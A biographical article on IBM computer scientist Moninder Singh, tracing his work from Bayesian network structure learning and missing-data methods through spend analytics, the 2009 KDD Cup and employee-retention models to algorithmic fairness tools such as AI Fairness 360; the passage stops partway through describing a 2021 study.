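# Moninder Singh: from learning Bayesian networks to trustworthy AI at IBM

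## Training and early work on learning Bayesian networks, 1993 to 1997

Moninder Singh is a computer scientist at IBM. An undated United Nations Development Programme author page, *Moninder Singh*, gives Singh's title as Research Staff Member at the company's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. Singh's publications run from a 1993 method for learning Bayesian networks, a kind of probabilistic model, to a 2026 toolkit for steering language models' behavior, which is listed in the ACL Anthology's *Moninder Singh*. Most of the evidence about Singh's career comes from the papers, the addresses on their first pages and collaborators' websites. dblp's *Moninder Singh*, a computer science bibliography entry, listed 13 journal articles and 47 conference papers as of July 2024. Munindar P. Singh, whose work on trustworthy AI is described in NC State's *Munindar Singh*, is a different person.

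Singh's first documented training was a master's degree at the University of South Carolina under Marco Valtorta, who works on reasoning under uncertainty. According to Valtorta's CV, Singh defended a thesis titled "Construction of Bayesian Network Structures from Data" on May 28, 1993. Singh and Valtorta's paper *An Algorithm for the Construction of Bayesian Network Structures from Data* (1993) won the best student paper award at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

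Singh then went from South Carolina to the University of Pennsylvania, and later to IBM, according to *Marco Valtorta's Home Page*. Singh and Valtorta's *Construction of Bayesian Network Structures From Data* (1995), the longer journal version of the prize paper, already lists a Penn address for Singh. The acknowledgements of Singh's *Learning Bayesian Networks from Incomplete Data* (1997) mention Ph.D. research and an IBM Cooperative Fellowship. Neither that paper nor Valtorta's CV gives a doctoral thesis, adviser or graduation date for Singh.

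### Bayesian networks and the K2 score

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable with a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. For example, a network might have three yes-or-no variables, flu, fever and cough, with an arrow from flu to each symptom. If 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of flu patients have a fever and 70% a cough, the probability that a patient has all three is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.056. Fever and cough tend to occur together because flu causes both. But once a doctor knows whether the patient has flu, the fever gives no further information about the cough. This conditional independence makes the model compact. A full probability table for flu and ten symptoms needs 2,047 numbers, while a network with an arrow from flu to each symptom needs 21.

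Structure learning means working out from data which arrows the network should have. This is hard because the number of possible graphs grows quickly, from 25 with three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ with ten. Finding the best-scoring graph is NP-complete even when no data are missing, so no efficient general method is known. Some graphs also can't be distinguished by collecting more data. The chain fever → flu → cough implies the same independence as the original network, so the two fit any dataset equally well.

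In 1993 researchers had two main approaches to the general problem. One was to test for conditional independence and keep an edge between two variables only if they stayed related whatever other variables were held fixed. In the worst case this means holding all the other variables fixed at once, which can divide the data into very small groups. Ten yes-or-no variables split 10,000 cases into 1,024 groups of about ten each, too few for a dependable test.

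The other way was to give every candidate network a score. Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits had published such a score in 1992, along with a search method called K2. For a variable i with a set of parents π, the score is

g(i, π) = ∏ⱼ [ (r − 1)! / (Nⱼ + r − 1)! × ∏ₖ Nⱼₖ! ]

Here r is the number of values the variable can take, j runs over the combinations of parent values, Nⱼ is the number of cases with combination j, and Nⱼₖ is the number of those cases in which the variable has its k-th value. If every network structure is equally likely beforehand, the joint probability of a structure and the data is proportional to the product of these scores over all the variables. The derivation assumes that the variables are discrete, the cases are independent, no values are missing, and all possible probabilities in the tables are equally likely before the data are seen.

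The scoring formula has a built-in penalty for useless arrows, as a small example shows. Suppose a yes-or-no variable Y is yes in five of ten cases and no in the other five. With no parent, Y scores 5! × 5! / 11!, or 1/2772. A candidate parent X divides the cases into two groups of five, with Y splitting 4 to 1 in one group and 1 to 4 in the other. Each group contributes 4! × 1! / 6!, or 1/30, and the product is 1/900. That is about three times higher than the score with no parent, so K2 adds X. If Y had instead split 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, the score would have been 1/3600, lower than with no parent, and K2 would have left X out.

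K2 starts each variable with no parents, repeatedly adds the parent that raises the score most, and stops when no addition raises it. To avoid cycles, it considers only parents that come earlier in a user-supplied ordering of the variables.

A bad order can make the network more complicated than necessary. If the three medical variables come in the order fever, cough, flu, K2 has to draw an arrow from fever to cough, because the two are related and it cannot yet use flu to explain why. It then needs arrows from both symptoms to flu. The resulting network is valid, but it has three arrows instead of two and no longer shows that the symptoms are independent given flu. With 37 variables there are about 10⁴³ orders, too many to try, and in an unfamiliar field there may be no expert who can supply a good one.

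### The CB algorithm

Singh and Valtorta used each approach for what it does well, with independence tests proposing the order and K2 building the network. They credit Herskovits with the earlier suggestion to pair the K2 score with tests so that no order had to be supplied. They called their version, which runs in rounds, CB after the initials of its two phases.

1. Begin with an edge between every pair of variables. Test each pair for independence, in the first round with nothing else held fixed, and delete the edge if the pair passes. Record which variables the test held fixed.
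2. Look for two variables that have no edge between them but share a neighbour. If that neighbour was not among the variables held fixed when the edge disappeared, point both arrows at it. Two unrelated faults that set off the same alarm form such a pattern, since the faults are independent until someone learns that the alarm went off. Where two such findings clash, mark the edge as pointing both ways.
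3. Extend the arrows with four rules. For example, if a points to b, b has an undirected edge to c, and a and c are not neighbours, then b must point to c, because the opposite arrow would have created a pattern that step 2 looks for.
4. For every edge still undecided between i and j, compute g(i, πᵢ) × g(j, πⱼ ∪ {i}) and the same product with the roles exchanged. Take the direction with the higher value unless it would close a cycle.
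5. Sort the variables so that parents come before children, and run K2 with that order.
6. Multiply the K2 scores. If the product is higher than in the previous round, return to step 1 and hold one more variable fixed in each test. Otherwise stop and output the previous round's network.

The user can also limit how many neighbours a node may have after step 1. If a node exceeds the limit, the program skips to the next order of tests instead of building a network from a graph that is still too dense.

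In step 5, K2 considers every earlier variable as a possible parent, including ones whose edges the tests deleted. It can therefore restore an edge that was deleted because of a false finding of independence, but it cannot correct a wrong variable order.

### How well it worked

Singh and Valtorta tested CB mainly on ALARM, a network of 37 nodes and 46 arrows that models problems during anaesthesia. They gave it 10,000 artificial cases that Herskovits had generated from the network, to see whether it could recover the original arrows. CB found 45 of the 46, but it reversed two of them and added 14 that did not belong. The data only weakly supported the missing arrow. The run took under 13 minutes on a DECstation 5000 workstation, and CB never had to hold more than two variables fixed in its independence tests.

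Singh and Valtorta attributed most of the extra arrows to the two reversals and some to K2's greedy search. Seven of the extra arrows, for instance, joined other variables to node 33, whose arrow to node 34 was reversed. As in the fever-and-cough example, K2 needs more arrows to fit the same data when the order is wrong.

They also tried a stricter variant, in which K2 could choose each node's parents only from those the first four steps had proposed, not from all the earlier variables. The table compares both versions with the results that the two authors quote for K2 with a correct order and for PC, a method by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour that uses only independence tests. PC ran on two separate sets of 10,000 cases.

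| Method on ALARM | Order supplied by user | Missing edges | Extra edges | Reversed edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PC, one dataset | No | 2 | 0 | Not given |
| PC, other dataset | No | 2 | 1 | Not given |
| CB, full order | No | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| CB, restricted parents | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The restricted variant looks much better and took under seven minutes, but the network with 14 false arrows had the higher K2 score. PC does not need a variable order either, and on this network it made fewer mistakes than CB about which edges exist. CB did remove K2's need for an order supplied by the user, but the ALARM results give no evidence that combining K2 with independence tests worked better than using the tests alone.

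A second network with a known structure, LED, uses eight variables to describe a faulty digital display. From 199 cases, CB produced one extra arrow and three reversed ones. The reversals occurred because some variables that are linked in the true model looked independent in this small sample. When the authors required the variable for the digit to have no parents, CB recovered the network exactly.

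The true network was unknown for two further datasets, so the 1995 article measured how well the learned networks predicted a class. On LETTER RECOGNITION, where the task is to identify one of 26 capital letters from 16 numerical features, the best network was right about 82.5% of the time, close to the best figure in the study that introduced the dataset. Finding that network required simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a dead end, because K2's greedy search produced a network too large to compute with.

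On SOYBEAN, a dataset for diagnosing plant diseases, networks learned with no restriction had the highest scores but the lowest accuracy, about 68%. Forcing the disease variable to be the root lowered the score and raised accuracy. Among the networks that greedy search produced under this rule, the one with the best score was right 79% of the time, and a lower-scoring one was right more than 86% of the time. A higher-scoring network can be less accurate because the K2 score measures how well a network models all 36 variables together. Modelling how leaf symptoms relate to each other can raise the score a lot without improving predictions of the disease. Even 86% was well short of the 98% that the dataset's creators had reported with another method.

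The 1995 article ends with a list of weaknesses. CB returns a single best network and treats it as the truth, even when another is almost as probable. The tests all use the same significance level (0.1), which will almost certainly admit some dependencies that arise by chance. The quality of the result is very sensitive to the order of the variables, so the rule for settling undecided edges needs improvement. The stopping rule is greedy, so the search ends after the first round without a gain, even if a later round might have found one. The article adds that most of the steps could run in parallel, though this had not been tried. In the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it stays manageable when each variable has few neighbours. The 1993 paper described a planned trial on a medical database with 147 variables, in which doctors would judge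 whether the network was plausible, but no such trial is among the four reported in 1995.

Other researchers soon began combining tests with scores. Spirtes and Meek (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks with Discrete Variables from Data*, credited Singh and Valtorta with "some success" and then presented a combined method that needs no ordering of the variables at any stage. It runs PC first, then starts a scored search from the result, adding edges and later removing them. The search moves between classes of networks that imply the same independences, so it does not waste effort on arrows whose direction cannot be determined from the data.

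Spirtes and Meek tested the combined method on random networks of ten variables. With 1,000 cases and an average of three neighbours per variable, it missed 8.7% of the true edges, against 28% for PC alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the combined method's advantage, because they ran PC at a very strict significance level that suited its role as a starting point. On ALARM, the combined method took about two and a half hours and made one error, a missing edge. Spirtes and Meek describe CB's error rates on ALARM as similar, which is fair for the restricted variant but too favourable for the variant with 14 extra arrows.

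Later studies reached different conclusions about such hybrids. In 2006 Ioannis Tsamardinos, Laura Brown and Constantin Aliferis introduced max-min hill-climbing, which uses tests to decide which pairs may have an edge and a scored search to choose and direct the arrows. It beat a range of rivals on average in their experiments and became a standard method. In 2018 Marco Scutari and colleagues compared the families of methods while holding the statistical criterion constant, and found hybrids neither faster nor more accurate than methods that use tests alone. CB's results against PC on ALARM fit that finding fairly well. CB stayed in use for a time. Valtorta mentions various applications, and a later student, Mark Bloemeke, reworked and extended the program.

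### Fewer variables and missing values

At Penn, Singh worked on the gap between score and prediction seen with SOYBEAN. He worked with Gregory Provan, whose address in 1996 was the Rockwell Science Center in California. In *Learning Bayesian Networks Using Feature Selection*, Provan and Singh (1995) proposed first looking for the subset of variables that gives the most accurate predictions, then learning a network structure over that subset.

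A second paper from that year, Singh and Provan's *A Comparison of Induction Algorithms for Selective and non-Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (1995), compared the selective network with the naive Bayesian classifier. The naive classifier is the simplest network for the purpose, with an arrow from the class to every other variable and no other arrows. The selective network did significantly better on almost all the datasets, whether the naive classifier used all the variables or only a selected subset. It was about as accurate as a network built on all the variables, and much of its appeal was that a smaller network takes less computation.

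In *Data Mining and Model Simplicity*, Provan and Singh (1996) studied a harder problem, the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain, where doctors and programs rarely get much beyond 60% accuracy. The simplest models did at least as well as the complex ones, even with only a tenth of the variables. Choosing variables therefore worked across these studies, but whether a learned structure outperformed the naive one depended on the problem.

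dblp also lists a 1996 paper with Kazuo Ezawa and Steven Norton on "goal oriented" Bayesian networks for managing risk in telecommunications, an early industrial application. Two other lines of work from these years had less to do with learning from data. One was path consistency, a technique for ruling out impossible combinations of values in constraint problems, and the other was planning the treatment of trauma patients.

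Singh's last paper of the period, published in 1997, dealt with incomplete data. K2 and CB both assume that every case is complete, but real records have gaps. The SOYBEAN experiments had treated "missing" as one more value a variable could take. Singh criticised this practice in the 1997 paper because a program may then group cases by whether a field was left blank. He considered replacing each gap with an average or a random draw no better, because the program then treats a guess as an observation.

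Sound methods already existed for estimating a network's probabilities from incomplete data when the arrows were known. The best known is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which uses the current probabilities to calculate the expected count of each combination of values, re-estimates the probabilities from those counts, and repeats. But EM does not produce a filled-in dataset, which K2 needs in order to choose arrows, so Singh alternated between EM and K2. His procedure first fills the gaps with random draws based on how common each value is overall. K2 then learns a structure from the completed data, and EM estimates the probabilities for that structure from the original data, gaps included. The procedure uses the resulting network to refill the gaps with better guesses, drawn at random based on what is known about each case, and the cycle starts again. It can also keep several completed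 datasets and merge the networks learned from them.

The method works when gaps in the data are random or depend only on recorded values. If the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, as when patients with the worst symptoms skip the question about symptoms, the method needs a separate model of why data are missing.

Singh tested the method on ALARM again, deleting values from 10,000 cases and using cross-entropy, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the learned distribution was from the true one. The cross-entropy was 0.04 with complete data, 0.05 with the new method when 20% of the values were missing at random, and 0.14 when 40% were missing. Filling the gaps by overall frequency gave a network far from the true one. Most of the new method's improvement came in the first cycle, so a user short of computing time could stop there. Results were worse with small samples.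 With 100 cases and 20% of the values missing, the network had 18 extra arrows and lacked 7, though K2's network from the complete version of that sample already had 13 extra and lacked 6.

Singh obtained these figures by giving K2 an order of the variables taken from the true network, a large advantage that a real user would not have. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of missing values and leave out the problem of finding an order, which CB was designed to solve. Singh acknowledges this and suggests replacing K2 with CB for real datasets where no good order is available.

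## Data mining and business analytics at IBM, 1997 to 2017

Singh probably joined IBM in or around 1997, though no source gives an exact date. That year Singh published a paper on an expert system for medical insurance with Leora Morgenstern, a researcher at IBM's Watson research center. The paper doesn't establish that Singh was already an employee, because Singh held an IBM fellowship as a doctoral student and may have started the work then. Morgenstern's IBM web page lists two other projects with Singh: an expert system for configuring life and property insurance products, and a program that would use knowledge of a single field, such as real estate, to interpret unfamiliar web pages.

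### Insurance rules with exceptions

The medical insurance system, BenInq, came out of a consulting project in which IBM Research updated much of an insurer's information system. Its main users were the employees who told customers whether their policy covered a treatment, and with what limits. In *Inheritance Comes of Age*, Morgenstern describes the text screens these employees had used before, with roughly one screen for each subject, such as drugs or immunisation. Nothing linked related screens, so if the payment rate for preventive care changed, someone had to correct it separately on the preventive care and immunisation screens.

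BenInq used a network of medical services instead. Its arrows mean "is a kind of" and carry no probabilities, unlike the arrows in a Bayesian network. Spinal manipulation is a kind of physical therapy, which is a kind of therapy. The insurer covers therapy, so the program can work out that the insurer covers spinal manipulation without anyone entering that fact.

Insurance rules have exceptions. For example, the drugs benefit does not cover over-the-counter drugs, even though they are drugs. The network therefore needs a second kind of link, which cancels a conclusion. One path runs from "over-the-counter drugs" through "drugs" to "covered", and a cancelling link runs directly from "over-the-counter drugs" to "covered". The cancelling link takes precedence because it concerns the more specific class. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning because, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact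 can overturn a conclusion.

The first version could determine only which benefit covered which service. Customers also wanted to know the limits, so the full system attached logical rules to the services, and each service inherited rules from the classes above it. A patient could normally have 20 physical therapy visits a year, or more on a doctor's written order, but the limit for spinal manipulation was about 30. Some services had two parent classes and could inherit rules from both. Genetic testing, for instance, is both a diagnostic service and a family planning service.

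Morgenstern presented the system as a rare industrial use of nonmonotonic reasoning. Researchers had spent two decades mostly on toy problems, such as concluding that a bird can fly and then withdrawing that conclusion after learning it is a penguin. The general form of the logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question posed in it. Inheritance with exceptions is a restricted form with reasonably fast algorithms, but nobody sold software for it, so the developers had to write their own. Many people on the project urged them to use an existing tool instead, though it could not handle exceptions. Morgenstern called the application a success.

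Singh's next projects had little in common, judging by the paper titles on dblp. In 2000 Singh and four colleagues published a paper on Algebra Jam, software for learning in teams. Papers from 2002 and 2004 covered security and privacy in connected cars. Another 2002 paper, on commonsense reasoning, had ten authors, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI.

### Cleaning up spending records

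By 2004 Singh was working on messy company data with Jayant Kalagnanam. That year, they and three colleagues published a system for matching the part numbers in bills of materials, the lists of components that make up a product. *Automated cleansing for spend analytics* (2005), which Singh and Kalagnanam wrote with three co-authors, deals with purchasing records.

A company that knows how much it spends with each supplier can negotiate better prices and buy from fewer suppliers. This is hard to work out in a large company, because invoices, purchase orders and ledgers from many departments and countries may record the same supplier under different names and describe the same product in different words. IBM also needed to combine the records of several clients, because it was taking over purchasing for other companies.

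The system had to recognise different versions of a supplier's name and give every transaction a standard product code based on a free-text description. The paper's abstract describes the methods only as techniques from information retrieval and machine learning, but the paper's references include several standard tools for both tasks.

One of these is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. "Harlow Paper Inc" and "Harlo Paper Inc" are one change apart, so they are probably the same firm. "Paper Inc Harlow" is many changes away, although it is the same name in a different order. The Jaccard measure, which divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both, gives the reordered name a perfect 1. But it gives 0.5 both to the misspelling and to "Harlow Paint Inc", which is presumably another company. Edit distance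 distinguishes these two, since "Harlow Paint Inc" is three changes from "Harlow Paper Inc" rather than one.

Comparing every pair of names is slow, because 100,000 names make about five billion pairs. Another of the cited methods first uses a quick comparison to put names into overlapping groups, then carefully compares only the names within each group.

Assigning product codes is a text classification problem. A program learns which words go with which code from descriptions that already have codes, then uses this to assign codes to new descriptions. The references include work on naive Bayes, the simple classifier that Singh had compared with larger networks in the 1990s. According to the abstract, the system was fast and accurate, though no figures are given, and IBM was deploying it for its outsourcing business.

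### The 2009 KDD Cup

The KDD Cup is an annual data mining contest. In 2009 the French telephone company Orange supplied the data, and entrants had to predict which customers would switch to another provider, buy a new product or pay for an upgrade. IBM won the fast track, in which entrants had five days to make their predictions. Singh was tenth of the 12 authors on the paper about IBM's entry.

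The data covered 100,000 customers, and even the smaller version had 230 variables. The organisers scored entries by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who left than to one who stayed. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because few customers leave, so a model could do well by predicting that everyone stays.

Much of the work was preparing the data. CYBAEA's *R used by KDD 2009 cup winner of slow challenge* quotes the IBM team's description. The team turned each categorical variable into at most 11 yes-or-no columns, one for each of the ten most common values and one for everything else. They replaced missing numerical values with the variable's average and added a column to record which values had been missing. For categorical variables, they treated "missing" as a separate value.

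In 1997 Singh had criticised both ways of handling missing values, but his aim then was to recover the true relationships between variables. In the contest only prediction mattered, and a blank field may itself help predict what a customer will do.

Some of the most useful variables did not have a straight-line relationship with the outcome. For example, customers who call very little and customers who call a great deal might both be likely to leave. The team built decision trees two to four levels deep on single variables and used the trees' predictions as new variables. They did the same with pairs of variables, hoping to capture effects that depend on both variables together.

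Niculescu-Mizil, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Winning the KDD Cup Orange Challenge with Ensemble Selection*, describe the winning solution. Ensemble selection builds a combined model out of a large collection of existing ones:

1. Train many different models, and have each one score a set of customers held back from training.
2. Start with the model that does best on those customers.
3. Try averaging in each model from the collection, and keep the one that improves the result most. A model already chosen can be added again, which gives it more weight.
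4. Repeat until the result stops improving or the ensemble reaches a set size.

A made-up example with four customers shows why this can work better than combining the best individual models.

| Customer | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | Left | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | Stayed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
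| D | Stayed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Models 1 and 2 both mistakenly rank customer B below customer C, so averaging them does not help. Adding Model 3 corrects the mistake, even though Model 3 is no better than chance on its own. Ensemble selection would therefore start with Model 1 and add Model 3.

Like K2, the method is greedy and never reverses a choice. It can pick models that happen to suit the held-back customers but do worse on new ones, a risk that grows with the number of models available. The method is still in use, and the machine-learning package AutoGluon includes a version that makes 100 picks by default, counting repeats.

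IBM's win took a lot of computing power. Yabaş (2014) reported in *Customer Churn Prediction for Telecommunications Industry* that IBM still had the top score for predicting which customers would leave, but that a vote among a few well-chosen models came close to the top scores with much less computation. The University of Melbourne team that won the contest's slow track fitted its models in about an hour, mostly on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

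### Predicting who will resign

Singh also moved from studying customers to studying employees. In 2007 Jianying Hu, Bonnie Ray and Singh published statistical methods for planning how to staff service projects. From 2011 Singh worked often with Aleksandra Mojsilović and with Kush Varshney, who had come to IBM from MIT in 2010. Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy joined them on a workforce paper in 2013, and all three later worked with Singh on fairness.

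The group first studied how productive sales forces were and how best to deploy them. In a 2012 paper, Jun Wang, Singh and Varshney examined whether selection bias distorts judgements of how well business decision models perform, using sales forces as the test case. For example, if managers send extra sellers to clients they already expect to buy more, sales to those clients may rise whether or not the extra sellers help.

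That same year Singh was first author, with Varshney, Mojsilović and four others, of a paper on using analytics to reduce resignations. In 2015 Ramamurthy, Singh and five colleagues presented a talent management tool based on employees' "propensity to leave". IBM ran a programme of this kind, Proactive Retention, on its own staff. Varshney's CV (2026) lists IBM research awards for proactive retention in the company's Growth Markets Unit in 2012 and 2013, so the 2012 paper and the programme were probably part of the same effort.

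The programme used pay to keep employees. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *AWP 4 Case Study of IBMs Use of Cognitive People Analytics*, a model used 11 elements to predict who was likely to leave, and the programme recommended salary increases. Slides from IBM (2016) list the steps as finding groups with high attrition, deriving rules that describe them, estimating future attrition and working out how people respond to incentives. The raises went to employees who had key skills and were very likely to leave, and the programme also considered factors such as job level, performance and time at the company.

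The last step matters because even when an employee is likely to leave, a raise is justified only if it lowers that risk enough to cover its cost. Suppose it costs $60,000 to replace an employee, and a $3,000 raise would cut the chance of leaving from 30% to 20%. The raise saves $6,000 on average, for a net gain of $3,000. If it would only cut the chance from 30% to 28%, it saves $1,200 and loses money. A company can rank employees by expected gain and give raises down the list until the next one would cost more than it saves. The IBM slides show a net benefit that peaks at $9 million, with attrition 2.7 percentage points lower. They also list a cumulative gross benefit in the hundreds of millions of dollars through June 2015.

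These are IBM's own figures, and figures like them are easy to overstate. If a model predicts 300 resignations among 1,000 employees, and 200 leave after the company gives them all raises, the raises appear to have kept 100 people. They kept only 20 if 220 would have left without them. The most reliable check is to withhold the raise from a random part of the group and compare resignation rates. A gross figure also leaves out the cost of the raises, which the company pays every year.

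IBM also had a commercial interest in the results. By 2013 it was selling retention analytics to other companies, as Dice Insights reported in *IBM Focuses Its Data-Analytics Tools on Employee Retention* (2013). The service used personnel records, customer-relationship data and social data, and IBM claimed it could determine why employees left. Prediction alone cannot determine this, because people with long commutes, for example, may resign more often because of the commute or because they live closer to other employers.

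The group also worked on choosing employees to retrain. Ramamurthy, Singh and others published a method for this in 2015, and Singh, Ramamurthy and Shrihari Vasudevan followed it in 2017 with a model of employees' propensity for re-skilling. Another 2017 paper combined several data sources to estimate how far one skill can substitute for another, which would help a company find staff who already have most of the skills a new job needs.

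Scores like these affect who gets money and opportunities. Two equally good employees may be paid differently because one is more likely to quit, while the other may be staying only because of a visa or a sick relative. If such constraints are more common in some groups, targeted raises can widen pay gaps even when every prediction is accurate.

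## The move to algorithmic fairness, 2017 to 2022

From 2018, much of Singh's work dealt with how to detect and correct predictive models that treat some groups worse than others. Neither Singh nor a colleague appears to have explained this change in print, but the list of co-authors on dblp suggests how it came about.

In 2017 Singh published two journal articles with Mojsilović, Varshney and others on problems outside business. One evaluated a programme for treating diarrhoea in Nigeria, and the other mapped philanthropic projects. That year Singh also worked with Ramamurthy on a system for predicting healthcare costs. In 2018 Singh, Varshney and six others published a method for searching national development plans for policies that match the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Two of the six, Serge Kapto and Devika Iyer, worked for the United Nations Development Programme. Singh, Kapto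 and Iyer also wrote an undated blog post, *Artificial intelligence and the future of our work*, which argued that the benefits of AI should reach the most marginalised people, though the post is about jobs rather than biased models.

By October 2018 Singh, Mojsilović, Varshney and Ramamurthy had all co-authored a fairness toolkit, so Singh probably moved into the field with colleagues from workforce analytics. IBM also had commercial reasons to support the work. Varshney's slides in *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) list brand reputation, regulation and a focus on social justice among the reasons trust in AI had become a business priority.

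### AI Fairness 360

In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in machine-learning models. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes how the toolkit works. The paper's 18 authors, including Singh, worked at IBM labs in New York State, New Delhi and Bangalore. They wanted to help companies use methods that existed mainly in research papers, and to give researchers a common way to compare them. AIF360 offered 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it, whereas most earlier toolkits could only detect bias.

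A user tells the program which outcome is favourable (such as getting a loan), which column holds the protected attribute, and which group has historically had the advantage. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, by which people should not be unfairly disadvantaged. The program can then measure bias in the data, apply a mitigation method, and measure bias again in the model's predictions. Mitigation can take place at any of three stages.

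| Stage | What changes | Methods in the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | Reweighing, optimised pre-processing, learning fair representations, disparate impact remover |
| During training | The way the model learns | Adversarial debiasing, prejudice remover |
| After training | The model's predictions | Equalised odds, calibrated equalised odds, reject option classification |

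Someone who buys a finished model and cannot retrain it is limited to the methods in the last row. Reject option classification, for example, changes decisions only near the cut-off, where the model is least certain. There, it gives the favourable outcome to people from the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to people from the advantaged group.

Two of the simplest measures compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

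statistical parity difference = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) − P(favourable | advantaged group)

disparate impact = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable | advantaged group)

Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Suppose a lender approves 30 of 50 applicants from group A, the advantaged group, and 20 of 50 from group B. The rates are 60% and 40%, so the difference is −0.2 and the ratio is 0.67. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign.

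Reweighing corrects the training data without altering anyone's record. It gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the number of people it would contain if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the number it actually contains.

| Group and outcome | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 25 |
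| A, refused | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B, approved | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B, refused | 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 25 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 50%. During training, an error on an approved applicant from group B counts 1.5 times as much as an error on one from group A. The weighting does not guarantee equal predictions, because the groups may still differ in other variables the model uses.

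Equal approval rates are also not always the right goal. Suppose the 30 and 20 approved applicants are exactly the people who would repay. The statistical parity difference is still −0.2. Equal opportunity difference, another measure in the toolkit, compares approval rates only among people who would repay, so it is 0. Bellamy and colleagues mention a similar public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and Northpointe, which makes software that predicts reoffending. The two disagreed mainly about which measure of fairness was correct. Other researchers had already proved that a model cannot in general satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

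Bellamy and colleagues tested the nine methods on US census incomes (45,222 records), German credit decisions (1,000) and US reoffending records (6,167), and repeated each test on 25 random splits of the data. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each of the two outcomes, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common one.

On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimised pre-processing made predictions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness a lot but significantly reduced accuracy, and the authors call the method brittle. The two equalised-odds methods had little effect on fairness or accuracy. Results on the reoffending data were more mixed.

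The fairness measures also varied much more than accuracy across random splits, especially on the small German dataset. A company that tests a mitigation method once, on a few hundred people, could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

### Singh's part in the toolkit

The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. In 2025 the *aif360* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms listed 358 commits, or saved changes, in the toolkit's code repository. Three were under Singh's name and 160 under the name of the main developer, Samuel Hoffman. But commits are a poor guide to work on design, research or writing. Varshney, who presented the toolkit's introductory video, had only two. The toolkit came with data from a US survey of medical spending, which Singh analysed in a paper the following year, so Singh may have worked on that part.

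Singh is listed as teaching introductory courses on AI fairness and on explainable AI with Yunfeng Zhang, Rachel Bellamy and Vera Liao at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2020 and 2021. In 2019, Singh and 19 co-authors first described AI Explainability 360, a companion toolkit for explaining models and their decisions.

### Race and medical spending

Insurers and hospitals try to predict which patients will need a lot of care so they can offer them extra help. Many use predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2019 that this can disadvantage Black patients. They studied an algorithm that guided care decisions for 70 million Americans and found that Black patients had significantly more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same high risk scores.

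Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, looked for the same problem in a public, nationally representative survey that follows people for two years. Their model, a logistic regression, used first-year information such as age, race, diagnoses and self-rated health to predict whether someone would be among the top 10% of spenders in the second year. They left out earlier spending and income, which are strong predictors, because a care programme can help with diabetes but can't change past spending. They trained the model on people who joined the survey in 2014 and tested it on those who joined in 2015.

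In the 2015 group, Black people spent an average of $4,000 in the second year and white people $5,900. Black people had slightly fewer chronic conditions on average, but they rated their health worse and went to emergency rooms more often. The model reproduced the gap in spending. The table shows whom it selected before and after the authors reweighed the training data, along with their average health figures.

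| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group selected | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Emergency room visits | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Nights in hospital | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

The disparate impact ratio rose from 0.64 to 1.11, while balanced accuracy fell from just under 73% to just over 71%. The Black patients selected still spent far more nights in hospital than the white patients, so by that measure they had to be sicker to be chosen, even though a ratio above 1 looks like overcorrection.

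The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. The model became slightly worse at finding people who would spend a lot, but spending is the flawed stand-in for need that caused the problem. A model could lose accuracy by this measure while getting better at finding sick people.

The model also used race as an input, so reweighing could raise Black patients' scores directly by changing how much race counted. An organisation that cannot use race in its predictions might see a smaller benefit. Singh and Ramamurthy call the work preliminary and say it would be better to base decisions on health needs than on spending. They offer mitigation as an improvement for organisations that will keep predicting spending.

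### Comparing models on five properties

A fairer model may be worse in other ways. IBM uses "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for research on making AI fair, explainable, robust and transparent, but a company that wants all of these needs to know whether they conflict. In a study with Singh as first author, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, tested four types of model on eight datasets. They measured five properties:

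- **Accuracy**, both ordinary and balanced.
- **Fairness**, using the disparate impact ratio.
- **Explainability.** A program called LIME estimated how much each variable mattered to a decision, and the authors checked this against the variable's actual effect on the model's confidence.
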